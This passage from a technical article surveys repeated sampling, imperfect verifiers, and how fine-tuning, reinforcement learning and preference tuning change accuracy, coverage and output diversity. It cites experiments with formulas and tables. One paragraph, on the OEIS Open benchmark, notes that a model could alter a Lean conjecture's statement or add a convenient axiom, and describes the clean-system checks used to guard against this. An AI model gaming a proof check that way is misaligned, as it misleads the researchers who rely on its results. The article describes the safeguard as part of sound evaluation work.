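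The same approach worked on the harder problems in MATH, where selection raised accuracy from 48.8% to 71.2%, with coverage at 75.0%. This is far better than the flat results from 2024, but the task was also easier, because it is easier to find a correct patch among eight than one correct answer among thousands of wrong ones.

Giving the judge more information can also help. For a fixed set of patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that access to the code repository raised the share of issues solved from 67.0% to 69.6%.

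In theory, even a weak judge can distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one if it compares them enough times. Suppose the judge prefers the correct answer with probability 1/2 + σ in each comparison. The majority of r independent comparisons is then wrong with probability at most exp(−2rσ²). For σ = 0.1, 300 comparisons reduce this bound to about 0.25%.

Language-model judges often make the same mistakes, so their judgements are not independent. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one changed the success rate by no more than 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority rejected more wrong answers, and using nine judgements raised the success rate by 4.8 points when there were 64 samples to choose from.

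A selector that works in one subject can also fail in another. Iyengar chose the answer with the highest score from Weaver, a system that combines several weak verifiers. This method was right on 86% to 93% of MATH problems, depending on the number of samples, but on only about 43% of GPQA problems, which was worse than using a single judge.

### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

Unit tests avoid the need for a judge's opinion, but they let some wrong programs through. The effect on repeated sampling follows from a short formula. Suppose a sample is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts a correct sample with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The user draws k samples and submits one of the accepted ones at random. Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a correct answer is:

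[t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p))] × [1 − (1 − t·p − f·(1 − p))^k]

The first factor is the share of accepted samples that are correct. It does not depend on k, so it sets a ceiling that more sampling cannot raise. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample, which rises towards 1 as k grows.

An imperfect verifier limits accuracy most on the hardest problems. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem in 30% of attempts, 96% of the accepted answers are correct. That share falls to 34% at a success rate of 1%, and to 5% at 0.1%. However, thousands of samples add most to coverage on problems with low success rates.

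Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They used HumanEval's original tests to accept or reject programs and the stricter HumanEval+ tests to decide which were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For several weak models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy, so repeated sampling with these tests could not bring them up to GPT-4o's level, even with unlimited attempts.

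They also accounted for the harm done by wrong programs that pass the tests. Each correct program earned one point, each accepted wrong one lost a set number of points, and computation carried no penalty. With a loss of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested. The models solve the easy problems in the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. This deterioration was gradual for the Code Llama models, and the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty was small. The effect came mainly from a subset of problems with poor tests, so better tests would raise the limit on useful attempts.

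Iyengar later found that, across 17 models, stronger models' wrong programs were more likely to pass HumanEval's original tests, with rates from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerned the share of accepted programs that are wrong. GPT-4o's wrong programs often pass, perhaps because they are nearly right, but it writes so few that most of its accepted programs are correct. Wrong programs make up a larger share of a weak model's accepted programs because it writes so many, even though they seldom pass.

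Checking only the final answer to a mathematics problem has a similar weakness. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, asked human experts to examine solutions that an automatic check had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions to problems where two attempts had been enough to get an accepted solution, and 49% where it had taken five to eight. Two language models that judged the same solutions rejected far fewer. The experts' rejection rates are much higher than those from GSM8K, where Brown and colleagues found mostly valid reasoning. But the GSM8K check included only 15 solutions to problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time, so it is weak evidence about rare successes.

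Verifiers also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues tested the known correct Python programs that CodeContests supplies for its problems. In 35 of 122 problems, at least one correct program failed, often because the tests expected one output where the problem allowed several. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of issues had tests that could give different results for the same program. The overall results were similar without those issues.

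Wrongly rejecting a correct answer does less harm than accepting a wrong one if the model can try again, but it can do real harm when there is only one attempt. Iyengar found that discarding software patches that a model rated below 0.5 reduced the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1% when there was one patch per issue. A strict filter became worthwhile with about four or more patches per issue.

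### Many attempts in 2026

Formal mathematics comes closest to having a perfect verifier. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system that runs many searches in parallel and checks the results with Lean. Using a frontier model with no extra training, it proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set based on a university mathematics competition. It also proved formal versions of all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its agents can divide a proof into parts and use Lean's responses as they go, so the system does more than repeated sampling. Brown and colleagues had suggested that this kind of feedback would probably improve on isolated attempts.

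Even a proof checker must be used carefully. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, each written in Lean. A model with access to the computer could try to alter the statement or add a convenient axiom. Adamczewski therefore compiled and checked each proof on separate, clean systems and confirmed that it proved the original statement. Even a valid proof may not settle the conjecture if the Lean version does not express what the mathematician meant.

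Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the conjectures with a limit of $50 each. On a random subset of 100, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% with a limit of $200. Each tenfold increase in spending added roughly ten percentage points, with no clear plateau. This growth resembles a coverage curve, but each model made one long attempt at each conjecture and could learn from its errors during it. More computation can therefore raise success without more samples. Adamczewski also compared these results with AlphaProof Nexus, which evolves a population of partial proofs and had resolved only 9% of the same conjectures at a similar cost. AlphaProof Nexus used an older model, though, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better.

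In software, developers run separate attempts and choose among them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports results for an open model from Nvidia. Several agents worked on the same task without communicating, and the model then compared their work. This raised scores on three versions of SWE-bench by 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, the model closed about 70% of the gap between a single attempt and the best of three.

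The largest recent effort was OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group with about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

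These agents could message others in their group, and the work on the problem involved 2.7 million messages, so they were not 10,000 independent samples. OpenAI encouraged different groups to try different approaches, then collected the most useful ideas and passed them between groups. It also gave the agents a solution to a related problem, which nearly 100 other agents had found, and switched to a newer version of the model partway through. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k therefore does not apply. The process was closer to one very large joint attempt, and a single success gives no estimate of how often another would succeed. Lean's role was also different. It confirmed the one proof the agents had found, after another 17 hours of work to formalize it, rather than sorting through thousands of finished proofs.

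## Fine-tuning on school mathematics: better first answers, lower coverage

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI varied the amount of fine-tuning while keeping the number of guesses fixed, whereas Brown and colleagues, three years later, varied the number of samples without changing the models. The 2021 paper introduced GSM8K and used its 7,500 training problems to fine-tune a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters. The model was trained to imitate a human-written solution to each problem, without human preferences or rewards for correct answers.

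Training continued for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set. The share of test problems the model solved with one guess rose almost steadily throughout, but the share it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply.

Cobbe and colleagues attributed the drop to overconfidence. After training on the same solutions many times, the model gives too much probability to its most likely answers, so 100 guesses cover too few of the possible solutions. A single guess doesn't reveal this, because it depends only on the model's most likely answer.

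The drop was a problem because they needed varied solutions to train a verifier. They stopped fine-tuning after two epochs, had the model write 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. The verifier, a second model, was trained to predict these labels. On test problems, it chose the solution it rated highest out of 100 new ones, and this combination slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters that gave one answer. Choosing among more than 400 solutions made the results worse, probably because the verifier rated some wrong ones too highly.

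The curves come from one model, with a fixed temperature of 0.7 for the 100 guesses, so they may exaggerate the loss of coverage. Coverage still fell in later experiments that varied the temperature.

### How imitation makes a model overconfident

Fine-tuning minimizes −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the example solution. This loss keeps falling until p reaches 1, even if the model already ranks every token of the solution first. If the model gives each token of a 100-token solution a probability of 0.9, it writes that exact solution about once in 38,000 samples. At 0.99 per token, it does so in 37% of samples. If the same confidence carries over to new problems, the model will write nearly the same solution to a problem every time, whether or not it is correct.

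The effect also appears in much simpler systems. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier to sort points into two groups. Once such a classifier separates all its training examples, further training mainly enlarges its weights, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 or 1. In their simulation, accuracy on new points kept improving while coverage fell.

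Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, found a large loss of coverage in a language model. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on 12,000 problems from MATH and tested it on another 500. The model learned to give the final answer directly, without any working:

| Epochs | 1 sample | 16 samples | 256 samples | About 4,000 samples |
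|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

On any single problem, a higher success rate means higher coverage, so accuracy can rise while coverage falls only if the model gets better at some problems and worse at others. Chen and colleagues found that the model became steadily more confident in its top answers, but that only a small share of its most confident answers were correct.

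They also tested which training problems reduced coverage. Early in the first epoch, training on problems of any difficulty level improved a measure of coverage with 256 samples. Near the end of that epoch, training on the second-easiest level no longer helped, and training on the easiest level made coverage worse.

Some of the coverage lost in the table may have come from lucky guesses. A model that gives answers without working, and is right 4.4% of the time, probably reaches some of its 82.5% coverage by trying many plausible numbers. When Chen and colleagues trained the model on worked solutions instead, the effect was much milder. Between the third and fifth epochs, accuracy rose from 9.0% to 9.9% and coverage with 64 samples went from 61.7% to 60.9%, a change within the margin of error.

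### Ten epochs on worked solutions

Dang and colleagues studied the problem in more detail with two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They fine-tuned both models for ten epochs on 30,000 examples from MetaMath, a collection that includes reworded versions of GSM8K and MATH training problems. They then drew 100 samples for each test problem.

Accuracy kept rising with more fine-tuning, while coverage with 4 and 32 samples peaked much earlier. Coverage was computed with the biased shortcut, 1 − (1 − p)^k, but with 100 samples and k = 32 the error is at most about six percentage points on any one problem.

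After temperature tuning, the loss was modest for small numbers of samples. The table gives GSM8K results for Qwen-2.5-0.5B, although the paper's main text attributes some of these figures to Gemma. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some point in training. The last column shows what would happen if someone could list the model's most probable final answers and try each once.

| Answers tried | Best checkpoint for that number | Last checkpoint | Last checkpoint, no repeated answers |
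|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.5% | 54.7% | 73.0% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 64.8% | 81.4% |
| 8 | 76.0% | 73.7% | 87.8% |

With four tries, avoiding repeats would cut the last checkpoint's failures nearly in half. But the best checkpoint had a similar gap, so extra fine-tuning was not the only cause of the repetition.

Dang and colleagues examined the variety among Gemma's 100 sampled solutions to each GSM8K problem. They counted the different final answers and the different sequences of arithmetic operations, and measured how similar the texts were in meaning. Variety fell on all three measures as fine-tuning continued. They concluded that the model was converging on a single line of reasoning for each question.

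Some of this narrowing is harmless. A model whose success rate on a problem rises from 50% to 90% will give fewer different answers, because most of its answers are now the correct one. The change in success rates on individual problems is better evidence of harm. As fine-tuning continued, the model came to solve some problems almost every time and others almost never.

### Average success and its spread

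Dang and colleagues connect this polarization to coverage with a short formula. Let m be the average failure rate across problems and v the variance of the success rates between problems. The chance of failing twice on a problem is its failure rate squared, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. Therefore:

coverage with 2 samples = 1 − (m² + v)

Suppose that fine-tuning lowers the average failure rate from 50% to 45% but raises the standard deviation of the success rates from 0.30 to 0.45. Accuracy improves by five points, but coverage with two samples falls from 66% to 59.5%, because the variance v increases by more than the squared average failure rate m² decreases.

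For more than two samples, Jensen's inequality gives only an upper limit:

coverage with k samples ≤ 1 − (m² + v)^(k/2)

Dang and colleagues call m the bias and v the variance, and use the limit to explain why coverage falls. But a drop in the limit does not guarantee a drop in coverage, and the limit can be far above actual coverage. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, the limit with ten samples is 97%, but actual coverage is 50%.

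A larger variance in success rates across problems can accompany higher coverage. Suppose one model never solves 10% of problems and solves each of the others 56% of the time. Another solves half the problems 25% of the time and the other half 75% of the time. Both have an average accuracy of 50%, and the second has the larger variance, but with 32 samples its coverage is almost 100%, compared with 90% for the first. With many samples, coverage depends mostly on how many problems have success rates near zero. In the fine-tuned models, that number grew along with the variance.

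### Why reinforcement learning may not restore variety

Dang and colleagues analysed whether reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, can bring back solutions lost in fine-tuning. They used a simplified setting called a bandit problem, in which the model repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of answers to one question. Several answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and one is wrong and earns 0. Each answer has its own adjustable score, and a softmax, the usual formula for token probabilities, converts the scores into probabilities.

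REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, draws an answer and, if it earns a reward, raises its score and lowers the others. With step size η, the average change in the score of answer i is:

η × pᵢ × (reward of answer i − average reward)

The factor pᵢ appears because the model can be rewarded for an answer only when it samples that answer. Suppose correct answers A and B have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the wrong answer has 0.1. The average reward is 0.9, so A's score rises by 0.06η on average and B's by 0.03η. A was already twice as likely as B, and the update increases that ratio even though both answers are correct.

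Once the wrong answer has almost disappeared, the scores barely change on average, but individual draws still move them. If chance draws make A dominant, drawing A again changes little, and the model seldom draws B, so B has few opportunities to recover.

Dang and colleagues state a theorem that, without a KL penalty and with small enough steps, the probability of a single correct answer is certain to approach 1. The theorem covers REINFORCE and a simplified version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that scores each answer against the average of a group of samples. The arithmetic above makes the tendency clear, but the printed proof has a gap. At one step, they show that the average of a ratio rises and conclude that the average of its inverse falls, which doesn't follow. In REINFORCE, if only correct answers remain, one of them can hold most of the probability for a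 very long time and still lose it to another.

A KL penalty prevents this collapse but does not make the correct answers more evenly likely. If training settles down, the reward for each answer must exactly balance the penalty for changing its probability. Answers with equal rewards have then grown by the same factor. The final probabilities are proportional to:

starting probability × exp(reward / β)

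where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two correct methods start at 30% and 1%, with wrong answers making up the remaining 69%. With β = 0.25, the methods end at about 93% and 3.1%. The rare method has tripled but is still 30 times less likely than the common one. If earlier fine-tuning had reduced it to one in a million, it would end at about three in a million.

This theory concerns variety among correct answers to one question, and losing that variety does not by itself reduce coverage. Coverage falls only if the model also uses its preferred method on other problems where that method fails, which the theory does not include. The theory also assumes a fixed list of answers whose scores can be adjusted separately, whereas a language model uses the same weights for every answer.

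Experiments with real models give more direct evidence. Dang and colleagues took several checkpoints from the fine-tuning of Qwen-2.5-0.5B on GSM8K and trained each further with proximal policy optimization, another reinforcement learning method. Accuracy kept improving, but coverage with larger numbers of samples sometimes fell. An earlier workshop version, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, also reports that reinforcement learning did not restore coverage.

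### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

An early checkpoint has better coverage and a late one has better accuracy. Dang and colleagues combined them by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

new weights = ½ × early weights + ½ × late weights

Averaging the weights produces one model that takes no more compute to run than either original. The technique, called WiSE-FT, comes from work on image classifiers. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) averaged a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, and found that an equal mixture was at most 0.4 percentage points worse on average than the best fixed mixture. Dang and colleagues took the early weights from the checkpoint after one epoch of fine-tuning instead of from the original base model.

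At some mixing proportions, the averaged model had higher accuracy than the last checkpoint and higher coverage than the early one. With equal proportions, both accuracy and coverage kept rising as the late checkpoint received more training. The averaged model also had a lower mean failure rate than the last checkpoint, and its failure rate varied less between problems.

The two more obvious remedies each sacrificed some accuracy. Stopping when coverage peaked gave up the later improvement in first answers. Raising the temperature made the last checkpoint's samples more varied and improved coverage, but also produced more errors. Min-p sampling, which excludes very unlikely tokens when the temperature is high, did not remove this loss of accuracy. In tests on GSM8K at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.6, no checkpoint from ordinary fine-tuning matched the coverage of the final averaged model.

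The gains held when answers were selected without the answer key. Dang and colleagues used majority voting and a reward model to select from several samples on 500 MATH problems, and the averaged Gemma model did 5% to 7% better than the last checkpoint. Starting reinforcement learning from the averaged model also gave higher accuracy with less data than starting from either the last checkpoint or an earlier one with good coverage.

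They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for five epochs on OpenThoughts, a set of 114,000 mathematics, science and programming questions with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, coverage did not fall, but its growth slowed while accuracy kept rising at a constant rate. Averaging the weights of the third and final checkpoints improved both. This extends the evidence beyond school mathematics, but 30 problems are too few to measure the gain precisely. The paper has no theory of why averaging works so well.

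### When repetition helps

Fine-tuning can narrow output outside mathematics too. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) tested nine models, including three that had completed only pretraining, and found that fine-tuning reduced the variety of their output. They attribute this to the model neglecting patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that the composition of the data also matters.

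But supervised fine-tuning does not always reduce coverage. It raised coverage for Codex-S, and *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes a form of it designed to do so. Even many passes over the same examples can help. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained base models on long worked solutions. They compared one pass over 51,200 examples with repeated passes over fewer examples, using 51,200 updates in every case, and averaged the results over two mathematics competitions and a set of science questions.

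Olmo3-7B reached 38.8% accuracy after 32 passes over 1,600 examples, compared with 17.2% after a single pass over the full set. Coverage, measured with 16 samples per mathematics problem and four per science question, was also higher, at 73.7% compared with 40.1%. The model solved more problems even though it showed the usual signs of overfitting, becoming more confident and predicting held-out solutions less well.

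One reason is that the model learned to finish its answers. After one pass, 24% of its attempts ended before the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. An unfinished attempt usually has no final answer to mark, so learning to stop can raise both accuracy and coverage enough to hide a loss of variety. GSM8K solutions are short, so there is less to gain from learning to stop.

Kopiczko and colleagues also held the number of updates constant, so they compared repeated examples with new ones, whereas Cobbe and colleagues kept adding updates on the same examples. Even with a fixed number of updates, too much repetition hurt the smallest model, Qwen3-4B. Its coverage rose from 28.8% with one pass to 50.7% with 16, then fell to 37.6% with 128. Its accuracy peaked earlier, at 29.1% with eight passes, then fell to 12.4%.

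## Human-feedback training and the variety of summaries and programs

Some researchers suspected early on that preference tuning, like fine-tuning, makes a model's answers more alike. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared models before and after preference tuning and found that variety fell sharply. Their clearest results come from summaries, which have no single correct answer, so the experiment could not measure coverage. Later tests with programs gave different results, because many of the varied programs that less heavily trained models write do not run.

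### Summaries before and after RLHF

The main experiments used LLaMA, an open base model with 7 billion parameters. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 120,000 Reddit posts with their summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human choices between two summaries of the same post. They used this reward model for RLHF, with the fine-tuned model as the reference for the KL penalty.

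They also tried using the reward model without further training, through best-of-16 selection, which draws 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one with the highest score. RLHF uses the same reward model, so comparing the two methods helps show whether an effect comes from the reward model's scoring or from the reinforcement learning.

To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1. Per-input diversity is the variety among the 16 summaries of one post, averaged over the posts. Across-input diversity is the variety in a set of one summary per post. A model that always summarizes a given post the same way, but summarizes different posts very differently, has low per-input and high across-input diversity. Per-input diversity is the one relevant to coverage.

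They used three measures:

- Distinct word sequences: the share of sequences of one to five words that are different from each other, with a correction for length because short texts otherwise look more varied.
- Embedding distance: a trained model converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The measure is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between these lists.
- Logical disagreement: another trained model judges whether one sentence contradicts or implies another. Contradictions raise the score and implications lower it.

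The exact figures are for OPT, a second family of open models that they trained in much the same way. For the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, the scores were:

| Measure | Same post, SFT | Same post, RLHF | Different posts, SFT | Different posts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logical disagreement | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

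Sixteen copies of the same summary would score about 1/16, or 0.06, for distinct word sequences. After RLHF, the model was therefore writing almost the same summary of a post every time. It still wrote different summaries for different posts, but the smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, lost variety across posts as well, with embedding distance falling from 0.73 to 0.63.

LLaMA's summaries of the same post also became much less varied in wording and meaning, but the level of logical disagreement between them hardly changed. Variety across summaries of different posts fell only slightly. Best-of-16 selection showed no such loss in wording or meaning for summaries of the same post, so the reward model's preferences alone do not explain the loss.

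When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty, per-input variety fell further and the summaries generally got worse. They do not explain this result, which is unexpected because a stronger penalty should in principle keep the model closer to the fine-tuned one, whose outputs are more varied.

The result also did not extend to longer answers. Initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions showed no meaningful differences in diversity. The researchers suspect that the measures suit short texts, and note that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which can distort the scores.

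### What RLHF gained in return

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety but improved quality, especially on unfamiliar inputs. They had GPT-4 compare each model's output with a reference answer. In summarizing both Reddit posts and news articles, RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning and best-of-16 beat both. The models had not trained on the news articles, and all three did worse on them by similar amounts. For general instructions, RLHF came first on every test set, and it kept its quality best on instructions with several steps, which differed most from the training data.

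The paper describes this as a trade-off between generalization and diversity. It also includes a small check with human raters, covering 25 inputs per test set. On news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 8% of the time, while the human raters preferred each of them 30% of the time. Twenty-five articles are too few to overturn the main result, but they suggest that GPT-4's ratings may overstate the RLHF model's gain on news.

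### What each measure detects and misses

All three measures agreed reasonably well with human judgements of variety in earlier research, but each can go wrong in its own way. Programs make this easy to see. These two functions both add up the whole numbers from 1 to a given limit:

```
def f(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        total += i
    return total

def f(limit):
    s = 0
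    for k in range(1, limit + 1):
        s += k
    return s
```

The programs use the same method and differ only in their variable names. Counting distinct word sequences would still make them look largely different, because most short sequences contain a renamed variable. Comparing their structure while ignoring names would show no difference.

A third function could return `n * (n + 1) // 2`, which gives the same results with a formula instead of a loop. Comparing the functions' structure would reveal this difference in method, which comparing their outputs would miss.

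Embedding distance is less sensitive to names and synonyms, so the two loops would probably be close together. But it depends on what the embedding model learned to treat as similar, and it doesn't measure whether a text makes sense. A broken program can therefore increase the apparent variety if it is far from all the others.

Measuring logical disagreement can detect differences that the other two measures barely register. "The poster should leave the job" and "The poster should keep the job" have the same topic and mostly the same words, but give opposite advice. However, this measure can miss differences that the others detect. If one summary mentions the poster's job and another mentions a quarrel with a sister, their content differs without any contradiction. Kirk and colleagues also compared individual sentences instead of whole summaries, so the measure can miss a disagreement that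 spans a longer argument.

### Counting only programs that run

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety has little practical value unless the outputs are good enough to use, since even random tokens are extremely varied. They propose a measure called effective semantic diversity, which counts only differences among outputs that meet a quality threshold.

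For programs, they could apply the threshold by running the code. They took 108 competitive programming problems and removed the question from each, leaving a prompt that describes the inputs, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and asks for a function that processes them in some way. The model decides what to compute, so there is no correct answer. Each model wrote 32 programs per task.

A program counts as valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns a result. Two valid programs count as the same if they return the same outputs on all the tests, even if their methods differ. The score for a task is:

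effective semantic diversity = number of different behaviours among the valid programs / 32

Shypula and colleagues compared base, fine-tuned and preference-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The table gives the change from supervised fine-tuning to later stages as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Values above 0.8 or below -0.8 count as large.

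| Measure | From SFT to DPO | From SFT to reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | −0.63 | −1.20 |
| Program structure | −0.90 | −2.43 |
| Embedding distance | −1.52 | −2.29 |
| Share of valid programs | +0.51 (not significant) | +3.19 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.39 (not significant) | +2.49 |

The preference-tuned models were clearly less varied than both the base and the supervised fine-tuned models when measured by embedding distance. Effective semantic diversity gave nearly the opposite ranking. Base models scored lowest, supervised fine-tuned models scored 1.36 standard deviations higher, and models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher still. DPO models did not differ significantly from either the supervised fine-tuned models or those trained with reinforcement learning.

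The reversal comes from the number of programs that run. Suppose one model writes 32 programs and only eight run, each with a different behaviour. Its score is 8/32, or 25%. Another model also writes 32 programs, and 28 run, but they show only 14 different behaviours. Its score is higher, at 14/32, or 44%, even though many of its running programs duplicate each other and none of the first model's do.

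A second analysis supports this explanation. When Shypula and colleagues compared only the valid programs, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than fine-tuned ones. So preference tuning had reduced the variety among valid programs, as Kirk and colleagues' results would suggest, but the increase in the number of valid programs more than made up for this.

The measured effects of reinforcement learning are large, but the evidence is narrow. Shypula and colleagues did not pair models from different developers' training pipelines, to keep the comparisons fair, which left only three reinforcement learning models to compare with fine-tuned ones, each tested with three kinds of prompt. All three belong to the Tülu 3 family, whose last training stage is RLVR. That stage, or the DPO before it, may have contributed to the gain in working programs, so the gain does not isolate the effect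 of reinforcement learning from human preferences.

Shypula and colleagues report the same reversal for 100 creative writing prompts, where a language model judged both quality and similarity. Their scores for individual models support only part of that claim. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the quality-weighted score averages 9.3% for the base model, 19.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 18.8% for the finished Tülu 3 model. The other two reinforcement learning models also average slightly below their fine-tuned counterparts. Supervised fine-tuning seems to account for the whole improvement, and later training raised quality about as much as it reduced variety.

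### Ten answers to the same question

A more recent comparison found a large loss of variety in factual answers. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from Qwen3-14B-Base and its instruction-following version. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Liu grouped similar answers into clusters and counted the clusters for each question:

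| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of clusters out of ten | 9.26 | 3.58 |
| Questions with a single cluster | 1.0% | 28.5% |

The two models differ by all of Qwen's training after the base model. Qwen's developers have not released a version with only supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of preference tuning from the effect of learning to follow instructions.

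Liu examined the training stages separately in two other model families. For Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, the average number of clusters fell from 9.28 to 8.63 with supervised fine-tuning and to 8.01 with DPO. Liu attributes the collapse mainly to DPO because the share of questions with a single cluster rose from 1.5% to 4.0% at that stage, but the two stages reduced the average number of clusters by almost the same amount. In Tülu 3, the average fell from 9.46 to 9.02 with supervised fine-tuning and recovered to 9.31 after DPO and RLVR. Preference tuning evidently does not always cause a loss nearly as large as the one in Qwen.

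The clusters are also a crude guide to meaning, because they are based on shared pairs of adjacent characters. Two answers join the same cluster if at least 40% of the distinct pairs found in either answer occur in both. "Watermelon seeds are harmful" and "watermelon seeds are harmless" share 22 of their 29 distinct pairs (76%), so the method would put these opposite answers in the same cluster. It can also separate answers that say the same thing in different words.

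When Liu regrouped the instruct model's answers by whether they implied each other, only 6% to 9% of questions had a single cluster, down from 28.5%. Grouping by embedding distance instead raised the share. Across all 790 questions, 79% had a single cluster, compared with 40% when answers were grouped by character pairs.

Answer length also affects the measured diversity. Liu tested the instruct model on 50 of the questions with different length limits. Its answers all fell into a single cluster on 32% of these questions when limited to 40 tokens, but on only 8% when limited to 200. The average number of clusters rose from 3.02 to 8.30. Part of this change may be superficial, because longer answers have more room for small differences in wording. But the base model had almost no single-cluster questions at any length, which suggests that some of the gap between the two models is real.

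Prompt format can create a gap in diversity even without a difference in training. Assistants normally receive questions inside a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, while base models usually receive plain text. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same nine tasks with and without the template. The plain prompt produced more varied answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short stories from one collection, the embedding distance between its versions was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

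The model's weights were the same in both cases, so a comparison between a base model and an assistant may partly measure the effect of the template. But dropping the template may not be a good way to gain coverage, because Yun and colleagues also found that performance on GSM8K depended heavily on using the same format as in fine-tuning.

### Why less variety need not mean lower coverage

None of these experiments counted the problems that a model solves at least once, and a diversity score cannot replace that count. Suppose a model must write a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n, and all 32 of its samples are correct. The programs all behave identically, so their effective semantic diversity is 1/32, or about 3%, the lowest score possible when any program runs, even though the model's coverage is 100%. If another model writes 32 programs that run and behave differently from one another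 but are all wrong, its diversity is 100% and its coverage is 0%.

A fall in measured diversity does not by itself show a fall in coverage. The preference objective tends to concentrate probability on favoured answers, but whether this lowers coverage depends on which problems lose their correct answers. For Olmo 3, researchers later measured variety among correct answers alone, but this still does not count the problems solved.

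Kirk and colleagues nevertheless suggest that supervised fine-tuning may be the better choice when a system samples many answers and selects among them, as in the verifier experiments on GSM8K. They did not test this, but it is a reasonable guess for a model as repetitive as their largest OPT model.

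## Preference tuning on hard mathematics problems

Mathematics problems have correct answers, unlike the summaries in Kirk and colleagues' experiments, so a loss of variety can show up as lower coverage. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) calculated how strongly preference tuning should favour the answers that most raters like, and designed a variant of DPO that favours them less. They measured how many problems each method solved in 128 attempts. The variant did better on the hardest problems and mostly worse on the others.

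### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

Suppose that raters compare two answers to a prompt, y and y′, and a share p of them prefer y. RLHF usually assumes that each answer has a reward r, and that the rewards determine the raters' choices as follows:

p = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))]

If a reward model fits these choices perfectly, exp(r(y)) is proportional to p and exp(r(y′)) is proportional to 1 − p.

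Training then searches for the model π with the highest average reward minus β times the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, π_ref. Written as one sum over all possible answers, the objective is:

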